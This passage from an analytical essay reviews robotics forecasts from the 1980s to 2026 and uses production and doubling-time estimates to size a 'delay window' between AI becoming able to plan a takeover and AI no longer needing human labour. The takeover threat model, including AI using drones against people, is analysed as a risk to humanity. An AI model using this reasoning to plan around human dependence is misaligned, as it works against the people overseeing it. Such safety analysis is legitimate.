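Carmakers were also disappointed in the 1980s, when industry hoped for "lights-out" factories that would need no workers and so no lighting. General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and automation. Robots were good at welding, because a car body reaches a welding robot in the same position every time, but they coped badly with variation. At a Detroit plant that opened in 1985, painting robots sometimes sprayed one another instead of the cars. A California plant that General Motors ran with Toyota did better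 with far less automation. The lights-out forecast had no single date, but even today's most automated chip plants need people for maintenance and repair.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published "A Robot in Every Home" in Scientific American in January 2007. He compared robotics with the personal computer business of the 1970s and thought a lack of standard software was holding robotics back. He set no date himself, but he cited South Korea's information ministry, which hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013, and the Japan Robot Association, which expected personal robots to be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025.

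The Korean target is now 13 years overdue. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, puts the market for cleaning and mowing robots, the kinds that households most often own, at about $10 billion. Roboticists did get free, widely shared software a few years after Gates's article. It made robots easier to build but did not enable them to handle household objects. Microsoft closed its robotics group in 2014.

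### Demonstrations that did not become products

Three later projects came closer to producing useful robots but still closed. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks founded in 2008, delivered thousands of two-armed Baxter and one-armed Sawyer robots to factories and laboratories. A worker could teach Baxter a job by moving its arms. Springs in its joints made it safe to stand beside but less precise than an ordinary industrial arm, which limited the jobs it could do. Rethink closed in October 2018 after a planned sale fell through.

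Rethink Robotics' machines did not fail because they wore out. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that a Sawyer in an Oregon factory ran for 35,236 hours before its owner shut it down in late 2025. That is nearly the working life Agility assumes for its humanoid Digit, although Sawyer stayed in one place and did not have to balance.

In October 2019 OpenAI's first robotics team showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. The team had trained the hand's control program in simulation, randomly varying factors such as the cube's size and the friction of the fingers so that the real world would resemble one more variation. The hand solved the cube 60 percent of the time, but only 20 percent from the hardest starting positions. By 2021 OpenAI had disbanded the team. Wojciech Zaremba, who led it, explained that robotics lacked the plentiful data available in other fields.

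Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed Everyday Robots in early 2023. More than 100 of its wheeled, one-armed robots had worked in Google's own offices, where they sorted rubbish and wiped tables, but none became a product. But Google's researchers used these robots to record the demonstrations that trained RT-1 and then RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. A list of closures therefore makes the technology look less successful than it was, because a failed company's research can still matter.

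### Driverless cars

In December 2015 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, predicted complete autonomy in about two years. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service by 2021, but in 2022 it gave up on Argo AI, the company it had backed to develop them. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 such predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those has come true.

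Most driving is routine, so a car can perform well in a demonstration and still meet situations that its developers never tested. According to The Verge, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that engineers need not solve the problem of someone on a pogo stick in the middle of a highway, because governments could ask people to be considerate. Brooks replied in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* that if asking worked, governments could end drunk driving the same way. He thought companies were more likely to restrict where the cars could go.

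Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, did roughly that. It began in a few areas it had mapped in detail and expanded city by city. It also kept people available to help. When a car's software has low confidence about what to do, it can send a request to a remote worker, who looks at the car's camera images and sends back instructions. Through an app called Honk, Waymo pays other people about $20 to do small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

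This help can run short when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe. A backlog of requests built up, and waiting cars blocked busy streets.

Even so, the service works. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers.

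Freeways have been harder. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo withdrew its cars from them in May 2026 after several safety incidents. On 11 November California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but its cars continued to drive on city streets.

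Setbacks like this matter a great deal when forecasts extrapolate exponential growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster with a strong record predicts that driverless cars will provide 2.2 percent of ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030, roughly doubling each year. If an accident or a regulatory backlash stopped growth for one of those years, the 2030 figure would be about 8.7 percent. The median expert forecast for 2027 is higher, at 7.3 percent.

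### Optimus and the laundry

Musk announced the humanoid Optimus in August 2021 and said that Tesla would probably have a prototype the next year. Tesla met that target, but its later targets for useful work and mass production have slipped. A forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus noted in September 2024 that Musk had announced Tesla would use the robots itself by 2025 and mass-produce them for other companies from 2026. Tesla also aimed to build about 5,000 in 2025. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and did no significant work in Tesla's factories. Tesla now plans to make its first deliveries to customers in 2027, at least a year late.

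Company founders have a reason to be optimistic, because optimistic forecasts attract investors and staff. AI researchers have less to gain, and surveys have asked them about physical tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers, about a fifth of those invited. The survey asked when AI would match or surpass human professionals at 32 milestones, and at least 24 people answered each question. The median researcher gave AI a 50 percent chance of reaching the laundry-folding milestone by 2022, about six years after the 2016 survey.

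*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a later survey that got a similar answer, but from only three people. Their median forecast gave laundry folding a 50 percent chance within 5 years of 2019 and a 90 percent chance within 15, by 2034. That second date has not arrived, and a missed 50 percent date does not prove a forecaster wrong, because half of such dates should pass without the event.

Robots can now fold laundry, but whether they have reached the milestone depends on the type of laundry. Rivière and Denain reported in February 2026 that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a 99.4 percent success rate and at about 60 percent of human speed. DYNA's machines also folded over 200,000 towels for ten businesses in three months. Physical Intelligence's robots successfully folded 95 percent of T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent of harder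 items such as jeans. They took about five times as long as a person on simple items and about twenty times as long on a T-shirt that was inside out. Robots therefore still could not fold ordinary laundry to the survey's standard of professional performance about four years after the median date.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The same 2016 survey asked when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets. The median answer was about 12 years, or 2028. In 2022 the robot Cassie set a 100-metre record for two-legged robots of 24.73 seconds. Four years later, humanoids beat human records at distances up to 1,500 metres. Those distances are shorter than 5 kilometres and a track is easier than city streets, but the researchers seem, if anything, to have been too pessimistic.

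Four-legged robots also became cheap quickly. Epoch AI finds that production rose from a few thousand a year to about 81,000 in 2025 and the simplest models cost about $1,600. Chinese manufacturers had undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent.

Cheap attack drones spread even faster. Epoch AI reports that production for the war in Ukraine passed two million a year, although it began in small workshops rather than conventional factories. Forecasters who look only at the machines companies promise can miss important ones. Brooks's 2018 predictions cover flying cars and underground car transport but not small drones.

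Rivière and Denain explain why robots have done better at moving around than at handling objects. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without harm, but it can't pick up a glass if its hand is off by that much. Moving around also involves fewer contact forces to control, so skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world. Some of the early successes are therefore little evidence of when a robot will be able to repair a pump.

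| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do any work a man can do | 1965 | 1985 | Not yet | 41 years late so far |
| A robot in every South Korean home | By 2007 | 2013 | Not yet | 13 years late so far |
| Musk: complete autonomy for cars | 2015 | 2017 | Tesla's taxis still had safety staff in mid-2026 | More than 8 years late |
| Ford: driverless ride-hailing | 2016 | 2021 | Ford gave up in 2022 | 5 years late so far |
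| Laundry folding at a professional standard | 2016 | 2022 | Towels and napkins, but slower than people | About 4 years late so far |
| Optimus for other companies | 2024 | 2026 | Deliveries planned for 2027 | At least 1 year late |
| A two-legged robot wins a 5-kilometre street race | 2016 | 2028 | Human track records fell in 2026 | Perhaps 2 years early |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within an area of a US city | 2018 | 2032 or later | San Francisco in 2024, with remote helpers | 8 years early |

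The last forecast is Brooks's own, and it is the clearest case of a sceptic who was too pessimistic.

### Brooks marks his own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He dated many of them "no earlier than" a certain year and others "by" a certain year. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up well, though he had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

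Brooks had predicted, for example, that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027, which some readers thought far too pessimistic. The share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent. He had also hoped that from 2025 onwards he would see a laboratory demonstration of a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house. He has seen none, and no longer expects a working product this decade. In mid-2026 he decided early that two predictions for 2028 would prove correct. They were that nobody would by then have deployed a robot that delivers parcels indoors, or one that helps old people with several tasks such as washing and getting out of bed.

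Waymo's robotaxi service in San Francisco is hard to judge against Brooks's forecast. He predicted that a driverless taxi service that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere, even within a restricted area of one city, would come no earlier than 2032. He concedes that Waymo's service looks and feels like that, but says it is not what companies had promised, because people step in remotely. He uses "hemming and hawing" for such cases, in which a technology seems to have arrived but depends on human help that companies rarely disclose.

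Whether a driverless taxi needs remote workers matters to the practical embodiment objection, because a taxi that needs them still depends on people. But passengers do not care, and a forecaster who predicted eight more years without such a service would have badly misjudged the market. Brooks seems to accept this in part. When he reviewed his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the largest US cities before 2028, he decided to count services with remote helpers. He expects Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and does not believe it can grow from ten to 50 in a year.

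Brooks's good record is weaker evidence of foresight than it might seem. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" can fail only if the event happens before then, so a forecaster who picks distant dates will usually be right. The record shows that his sceptical forecasts were more accurate than the executives' optimistic ones, but not that he can tell when slow progress in a technology will speed up.

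Brooks completely missed one such change, the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by January 2026. The total grew by about 38 percent a year for eight years, which he calls very high for any complex technology. Even a physical technology like a rocket can spread quickly once it works reliably and its maker has a use for it.

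Amara's law holds that people overestimate the effects of a technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) applies it to GPS. The US military launched the first satellites in 1978 to guide bombs, nearly cancelled the programme several times, and first used GPS in combat in 1991. Today GPS helps run power grids and guides planting on farms. Brooks thinks people are probably underestimating AI in the long run too, but leaves open how long the long run will be.

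In the same essay, Brooks mocks a forecast, reported in the press that week, that robots would cut the number of US grounds and maintenance workers from 1 million to 50,000 in 10 to 20 years. He counted no robots working in those jobs and no realistic demonstrations of robots doing them. The earliest date for the predicted drop is September 2027, and people still do nearly all of this work.

### Two readings of the record

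Lee takes the record to mean that physical technology always takes longer than people expect. In their debate, he and Cotra discuss one of his own mistaken forecasts. Six years earlier, he had gone to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but most people still never see its robots.

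Lee suspects that Starship's robots needed too much repair and human attention for a business with thin margins. He does not think the company was waiting for a breakthrough. Brooks notes that each delivery by such a robot involves at least three people: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over. Lee expects humanoids to face the same difficulties on a larger scale. He thinks that even after someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce at least 100 million humanoids that are cheap and easy to repair.

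Cotra blames software more than hardware for the limitations of today's humanoids, and she thinks software held back driverless cars too. If she is right, the failures of earlier robotics efforts are poor evidence about the present one, in which general models can follow instructions and transfer some skills between tasks. OpenAI's first robotics team fits her account, because it had a capable robotic hand but closed for lack of data. Progress in running fits too, because better training in simulation helped two-legged robots improve very quickly, although better motors also helped.

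One weakness of her reading is that supporters of earlier waves also thought they had found what robots lacked, as Gates did with standard software. Lee's reading has the opposite weakness, because "it always takes longer" is a rule about averages and can't be used to predict when something like Waymo or the attack drone will arrive.

Both readings can be true of the same machine at different times. Waymo spent most of its first decade making its software reliable, which supports Cotra. Since then it has had to build cars, win over regulators and hire helpers, city by city, which supports Lee. A robot that could do any physical job might therefore become capable quite suddenly and still take years to become common.

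Progress over the next few years could help separate the two. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 tasks. Robots were already in full commercial use for two, picking varied items in warehouses and inspecting things underwater. They were in limited use for two more, delivering food and carrying people around buildings. They could do another three in the laboratory: sorting packages, folding laundry and tidying a bedroom. They did the other seven, including cooking, cleaning a kitchen and assembling furniture, badly or only in fragments.

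If Cotra is right about software, many of those seven tasks should improve at about the same time, because one better model would help with all of them. Counting the tasks that reach the laboratory stage would test her claim. If Lee is right about everything else, robots will master tasks in the laboratory but stay there for years because of repairs, cost and human supervision. His claim could be tested by measuring how long tasks take to move beyond the laboratory.

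As another test, Cotra suggests asking whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If someone could, the remaining problem would be price, which usually falls as production grows. If nobody knows how at any price, the body is a real obstacle that better software may not remove. She also said she would move her forecast later if general-purpose robot models made no progress for a couple of years. Google DeepMind's results from November 2026 suggest these models are still improving, at least on the tasks the company chose.

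### Warnings of a bubble and current forecasts

Even people who build humanoids worry that investors expect too much too soon. Brooks cites a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025 in which leaders of humanoid companies called the robots overhyped. One of them, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, compared today's machines to the Newton, a handheld computer that Apple launched too early. A month earlier, China's economic planning agency warned of a possible bubble because more than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoids and many of the machines were similar.

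Some people remain optimistic. The founder of a humanoid conference told Fortune (2025) at the event that same December that many researchers expect physical forms of AI to become normal, and that the only question is how long it will take.

Forecasts of investment have been wrong too. State of AI, which publishes yearly predictions, expected investment in humanoids to fall, but it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. The group says it was right about the product but wrong about the capital, and it now tracks whether customers renew their contracts and how often people have to intervene.

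Some current forecasts will be easy to check. According to Fortune (2026), Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. IDC counted close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, so companies would have to ship about 65,000 in the second half to reach the bank's figure. Brooks mentions a much higher forecast from the head of a humanoid company, that 10 percent of US households will have a humanoid by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots. If shipments grew by the same percentage each year between the bank's two figures, worldwide shipments from 2026 to 2030 would total only about 2.4 million.

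Epoch AI and Metaculus released a set of robotics questions in April 2026. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which combines the answers into a single estimate.

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer? | August 2030 | 19 |
| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house? | August 2032 | 16 |
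| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| Will a military deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |

The computer estimate is from Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* as of June 2026, and the others are from Metaculus on 5 December. So few people answered the first two questions that a few new forecasters could move those estimates by years.

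The estimate that robots will be able to build a house by August 2032 looks early. In February 2026, assembling a flat-pack shelf was still at an early research stage. In the best demonstration that Rivière and Denain found, a robot held the planks in position while a person drove the screws. Robots would have to progress from that to building foundations, walls and a roof in six and a half years. However, forecasters have recently come to expect faster progress. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 45 percent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, they gave it a 74 percent chance.

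The computer and house questions are both about what robots will be *able* to do. If a robot on sale in 2030 can build a computer unaided, Cotra will have been right that software was the main thing missing. Lee could still be right if computer makers keep hiring people because the robot costs too much to buy and repair.

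## How fast robotics would have to move for the bottleneck to end

Judging the practical embodiment objection requires comparing forecasts of when robots will be capable with forecasts of when AI will be able to take over. Suppose robots can replace all human labour in 2040. If AI can plan a takeover in 2028, it will still need people for twelve years. If it can't do so until 2045, robots will already have been doing the physical work for five years, so AI's need for human labour will have provided no protection.

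### The delay window

Let A be the date when AI could plan and direct a takeover, and R the date when AI could do without human labour. The delay window, D, is the time between them:

D = R − A

The physical bottleneck matters only if D is long enough for people to use. If D were three months, people might spend all of it working out what was happening.

Published forecasts imply very different windows. Amodei says powerful AI could arrive by the start of 2028, though he allows that it could take much longer. Such a system would nearly meet the requirements for A, because it could work for weeks without supervision and give directions to people. If A is the start of 2028, the window is about 8 years on Cotra's forecast of self-sufficient AI by 2036, and about 48 years on Lee's median of 50 years.

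Subtracting one person's date from another's is risky because the two dates are linked. In her debate with Lee, Cotra explains that her forecast already assumes big increases in AI's general intelligence. If those increases came later than she expects, both A and R would move, and the window might stay about the same length.

R also depends on how soon robots become good enough to do the remaining jobs and how soon the world makes enough of them. Most of the available numbers are about production. They give a rough idea of how long AI would have to wait even if a perfect robot design appeared on the day AI became able to plan a takeover. The wait would be shorter if companies had already built millions of robots that needed only better software.

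### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed study of robot production is the one that Epoch AI published in April 2026. It supposes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, and asks how quickly factories could supply them. It starts from these estimates:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
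| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling at this rate, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Epoch AI considers this very speculative. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The growth of four-legged robots is a more reliable guide, because customers use them for inspection and security. Wheeled robots have the largest number in the table, but it is the least relevant to the bottleneck because most of them are vacuum cleaners.

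Humanoid production has kept growing fast since then. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same starting figure as Epoch AI. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) ("Humanoid shipments pass 16,000 in the third quarter") reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 from July to September alone, as many as in all of 2025.

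If the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third, the year's shipments will total about 54,000 robots. Shipments would then be doubling about every seven months, slightly slower than before. However, most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. In the first half of the year, 13 percent of shipments went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics, about 4,000 robots in all.

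Market analysts expect growth to slow. IDC (2026) forecast in April that shipments would pass 510,000 in 2030. To get there from about 54,000 in 2026, shipments would have to double roughly every 15 months. Fortune (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Omdia that shipments of advanced robots could pass 1 million a year by the early 2030s. These forecasts are for an ordinary market, and they would be far too low if a robot that could do almost any manual job went on sale in 2028.

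### Wartime production as a guide

To estimate what would happen in that case, Epoch AI looked at how factories responded when a war suddenly raised demand for complicated goods.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
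| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 time | 4.65 times |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 time | 1.7 times |

In the cases that Epoch AI considers most comparable to robotics, the surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Production of four-legged robots doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. A similar surge would raise that factor to between about 3.2 and 5.1, and production would then double about every five to seven months.

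Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than tanks, so investors might spend more on making them than governments spent on any of these products. But a government at war can order a car company to make aeroplanes. Epoch AI does not know which of these differences matters more. Fast growth can also take time to produce much. In the rubber case, the United States needed four years to build the industry from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding.

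### Factories and gears

To make more robots, a company first needs factory space. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and Epoch AI thinks 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if funding is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant there is faster, taking 6 to 10 months.

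Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, which is a small workforce for an industry of that size.

The estimate of factory space is based on a plant that has not yet reached its planned output. Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory in Oregon has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year, but at the time of the study it made between 150 and 500. Epoch AI assumes the plant can reach 60 percent of its target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. That is still reasonable for a mature industry, because car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, and cars are larger machines.

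The supply of parts is a tighter limit. The world already makes far more cameras, batteries and bearings than humanoids would need. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that sit between a motor and a joint. A small motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades some of the speed for enough force to lift a limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

The humanoid in Epoch AI's calculation needs six reducers of the planetary type, used in joints that carry weight, such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year:

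3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Manufacturers make 2 million a year of another type of reducer, common in elbows, and each robot needs four, so the limit is again 500,000 robots a year. These figures assume that humanoids get every reducer, but other industries use them too, so the real limit is lower. If humanoid production doubled every six months from its 2025 level, it would reach 500,000 a year around the end of 2027.

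The limit is temporary. Precision reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding quickly. Epoch AI thinks it reasonable to expect output to quadruple by 2030 without a sudden increase in demand, and to grow 10- to 30-fold with one.

However, the robot in this calculation is fairly cheap and doesn't have very dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators per hand, and if other companies built similar hands, each robot might need three times as many reducers or more. Simple grippers may be enough for warehouses, but the repairs that keep a power station running might need better hands, in which case the robots AI depends on most would also be the hardest to make in large numbers.

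### The range for 2030

Epoch AI combines these limits in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027, when humanoid production might be about 200,000 a year. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year seems clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million a year is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the new factories open on time. More than 15 million a year would take unusually good luck. The wartime comparisons alone gave a higher range of 10 to 30 million.

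Other robots could be mass-produced sooner. The study gives a central estimate of 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year by the same date, and describes 100 to 200 million drones as achievable. An AI that wanted to attack people might find these more useful than humanoids, but they would help much less with maintenance.

Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a far more optimistic estimate. Carmakers produce about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year, and a robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If car factories switched to making robots and were half as efficient, they could make close to a billion a year, perhaps reaching that rate in under five years.

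A robot's weight is a poor measure of the parts it needs. A billion humanoids like those Epoch AI describes would need 6 billion planetary reducers, about 2,000 times what the world makes now. Todd acknowledges that some part, such as a particular sensor, might limit production, and that scaling up would take much longer if companies could not convert car factories. As a lower bound on the growth rate, he notes that many large companies have kept growing by about 30 percent a year, doubling in a little over two and a half years.

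### Counting the doublings

The effect of these growth rates is easy to calculate. Suppose AI needs the world to make 10 million humanoids a year. The number of doublings from the 2025 level is

log₂(10,000,000 / 16,000) ≈ 9.3

and the time this takes is 9.3 multiplied by the doubling time. The next table also gives the time for a smaller and a larger target.

| Doubling time | To 1 million a year | To 10 million a year | To 100 million a year |
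|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.0 years | 4.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 9 months | 4.5 years | 7.0 years | 9.5 years |
| 1 year | 6.0 years | 9.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 2 years | 11.9 years | 18.6 years | 25.2 years |

Counting from mid-2025, production would reach 10 million a year in early 2030 at the fastest of these rates and in early 2044 at the slowest. The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the target. If AI needed ten times as many robots, production would have to double only 3.3 more times, which would take less than two years at a six-month doubling time.

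Lee's date for R is so late mostly because he thinks a fully capable prototype is a long way off. He allows 10 to 20 years to go from that prototype to 100 million humanoids. If production started at the 2025 level and doubled about every 10 months, the total number built would reach 100 million in ten years. If it doubled about every 22 months, that would take twenty years. Neither rate is slow compared with other industries.

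### Robots that wear out

Production figures overstate how many robots are at work if the robots break quickly. To keep N robots in service when each lasts L years, factories have to make N/L new ones every year just to replace those that wear out. For a fleet of 10 million:

| Working life | Replacements needed each year |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 million |
| 2 years | 5 million |
| 6 months | 20 million |
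| 1 month | 120 million |

Agility assumes, without having tested it, that its Digit robot will last five years. If robots lasted only a month, maintaining a fleet of 10 million would take far more new robots each year than Epoch AI thinks the world could make by the end of 2030, even with very good luck.

The same calculation gives the largest fleet that a given level of production can support. Reducers currently limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year. At that rate, the fleet could never exceed 2.5 million if the robots lasted five years, or about 42,000 if they lasted a month.

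If a robot breaks after a month, though, a mechanic could replace a worn-out motor and keep the rest. The replacement figures are therefore a worst case that assumes no repairs. With repairs, the important questions are how many motors and reducers wear out each year and whether robots can install the new ones.

### Forethought's estimate of a one-year doubling

The calculations so far are for factories run by people. Growth could be much faster if robots built the factories and the next robots, because each new robot would help build more. Forethought calls this accelerating growth an industrial explosion.

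Forethought expects this to begin only after AI has surpassed people at mental work, which implies a delay between the two. Physical work offers less training data, robots can't be copied like software, and chips and algorithms are improving faster than robots.

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Using two methods, Forethought estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. It assumes today's physical technology and a practically unlimited supply of cheap AI thinking.

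One calculation asks how quickly factories could pay for more factories. In 2022, US manufacturers used about $5.40 worth of buildings and machines for every $2.60 of value they added in the year. If all that value went into new buildings and machines, the stock would double in

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2 years

Forethought then adjusts for several factors this leaves out. Fast construction costs more, and robots would have to replace the people who do roughly half of the work of making machines. But automated factories could run day and night. Forethought thinks the longer hours outweigh the other two factors, and that very capable AI management could cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. The resulting doubling time is about a year or less.

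The adjustment for better management is mostly a judgement, and without it the estimate would be closer to two years. The calculation also treats all manufacturing as if it could make more factories. Much of the value that manufacturers add comes from food, medicines and clothes, and the plants that make these cannot make machinery such as excavators. The calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

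The other calculation asks how long a humanoid would take to earn the cost of building another one. Forethought imagines robots that do every physical job as well as a person. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock would do three times as many hours, and AI direction might make it twice as productive, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If a humanoid costs $100,000, then

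100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

Forethought considers this estimate too simple. A company that makes a few thousand robots can spread the cost of a factory over ten years, but if the number of robots doubles every few months, new factories are needed just as often. Building those factories in weeks would be extremely expensive and perhaps impossible. These costs stop mattering much when doubling takes about two years. That raises the estimate to between one and two years, and Forethought then halves it because robot makers would no longer have to pay people for design and management.

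The time a robot takes to earn back its price is a weak guide to growth. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker on $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. Yet his model of a fully automated economy takes about a year to double, because a robot's earnings can buy another robot only if the steel, the electricity and the factory to make it exist. Wages would also fall as robots multiplied, so later robots would take longer to earn back their cost. Forethought gives this second method, based on payback time, less weight than the first.

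Wear would lengthen any such estimate. A fleet that would double every year without failures adds about 0.69 robots per existing robot per year. If robots fail at a steady rate and last five years on average, the doubling time rises to 1.4 years. If they last two years, it rises to 3.6 years. If they last less than about 17 months, the fleet shrinks because robots wear out faster than they can build replacements.

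Forethought's own conclusion is less definite than "about one year". Its appendix puts initial doubling times "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades", and adds that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years while demand for them was high.

### What a whole economy would need

Binder's method includes every industry that supplies another, which avoids the main weakness of Forethought's first calculation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests how much the one-year result depends on its assumptions. If factories keep their present hours, the doubling time is 1.2 years, or 2.1 years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected. If factories are staffed at all hours, it is just under 11 months, but higher mining and energy costs and the time it takes to build things raise it to 1.2 years. If people also consume a good share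 of the output, it rises to about 2.2 years.

Growth stays fast under all of these changes, so the estimate of one to two years is fairly robust as long as machines can do all the work. But the model describes an economy that is already mostly heavy industry. Today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in two more, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

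Binder argues that delays in adopting the technology hardly matter, because nobody knows whether artificial general intelligence will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and a few years is "a rounding error" by comparison. That is a fair argument about when explosive growth will begin. But the delay window starts when the AI arrives, so an adoption delay of a few years could take up the whole window.

Growth might also speed up once it started. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings would then take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a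 quarter years, compared with nine years at a constant rate.

Forethought suggests that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A reader of Forethought's post objected that the minimum doubling time could be much longer for a solar-powered factory that copies itself, because of the energy it needs. This disagreement hardly affects the delay window, because AI would have stopped needing people long before doublings became that fast.

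### AI that speeds up robotics

The delay window begins when very capable AI arrives, and such AI could help to close it. Amodei expects it to speed up robotics research. If the remaining work would take G years at the ordinary pace, and AI makes all of it go s times as fast, the window is

D = G / s

If AI made robotics progress three times as fast, a ten-year gap would last 3.3 years. The 48-year gap between Amodei's early date and Lee's median would last 16 years at triple speed and about 5 at ten times the speed. Cotra's 8-year gap should not be divided this way, because her forecast already includes much of this help from AI.

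AI probably could not speed up everything equally. It can design a gearbox in an afternoon, but someone still has to pour the factory's concrete and wait for it to set. Suppose six of the ten years are research and four are construction and testing. If AI triples the speed of research but cannot speed up the rest, the window lasts 2 + 4 = 6 years, and even infinitely fast research would only shorten it to four.

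The length of that slow part is uncertain. Chinese companies can already build factories in well under a year. Testing whether a robot lasts five years is harder to rush, although engineers can run parts continuously or under heavier loads to find weaknesses sooner. An AI might also skip some testing and accept more breakdowns than a business would.

The speed-up could also begin before A, because AI that cannot yet plan a takeover could still improve robot software and factory design for several years. That would bring R closer before the window opened, and anyone who measured only the progress after A would miss this earlier progress.

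### Short and long AI timelines

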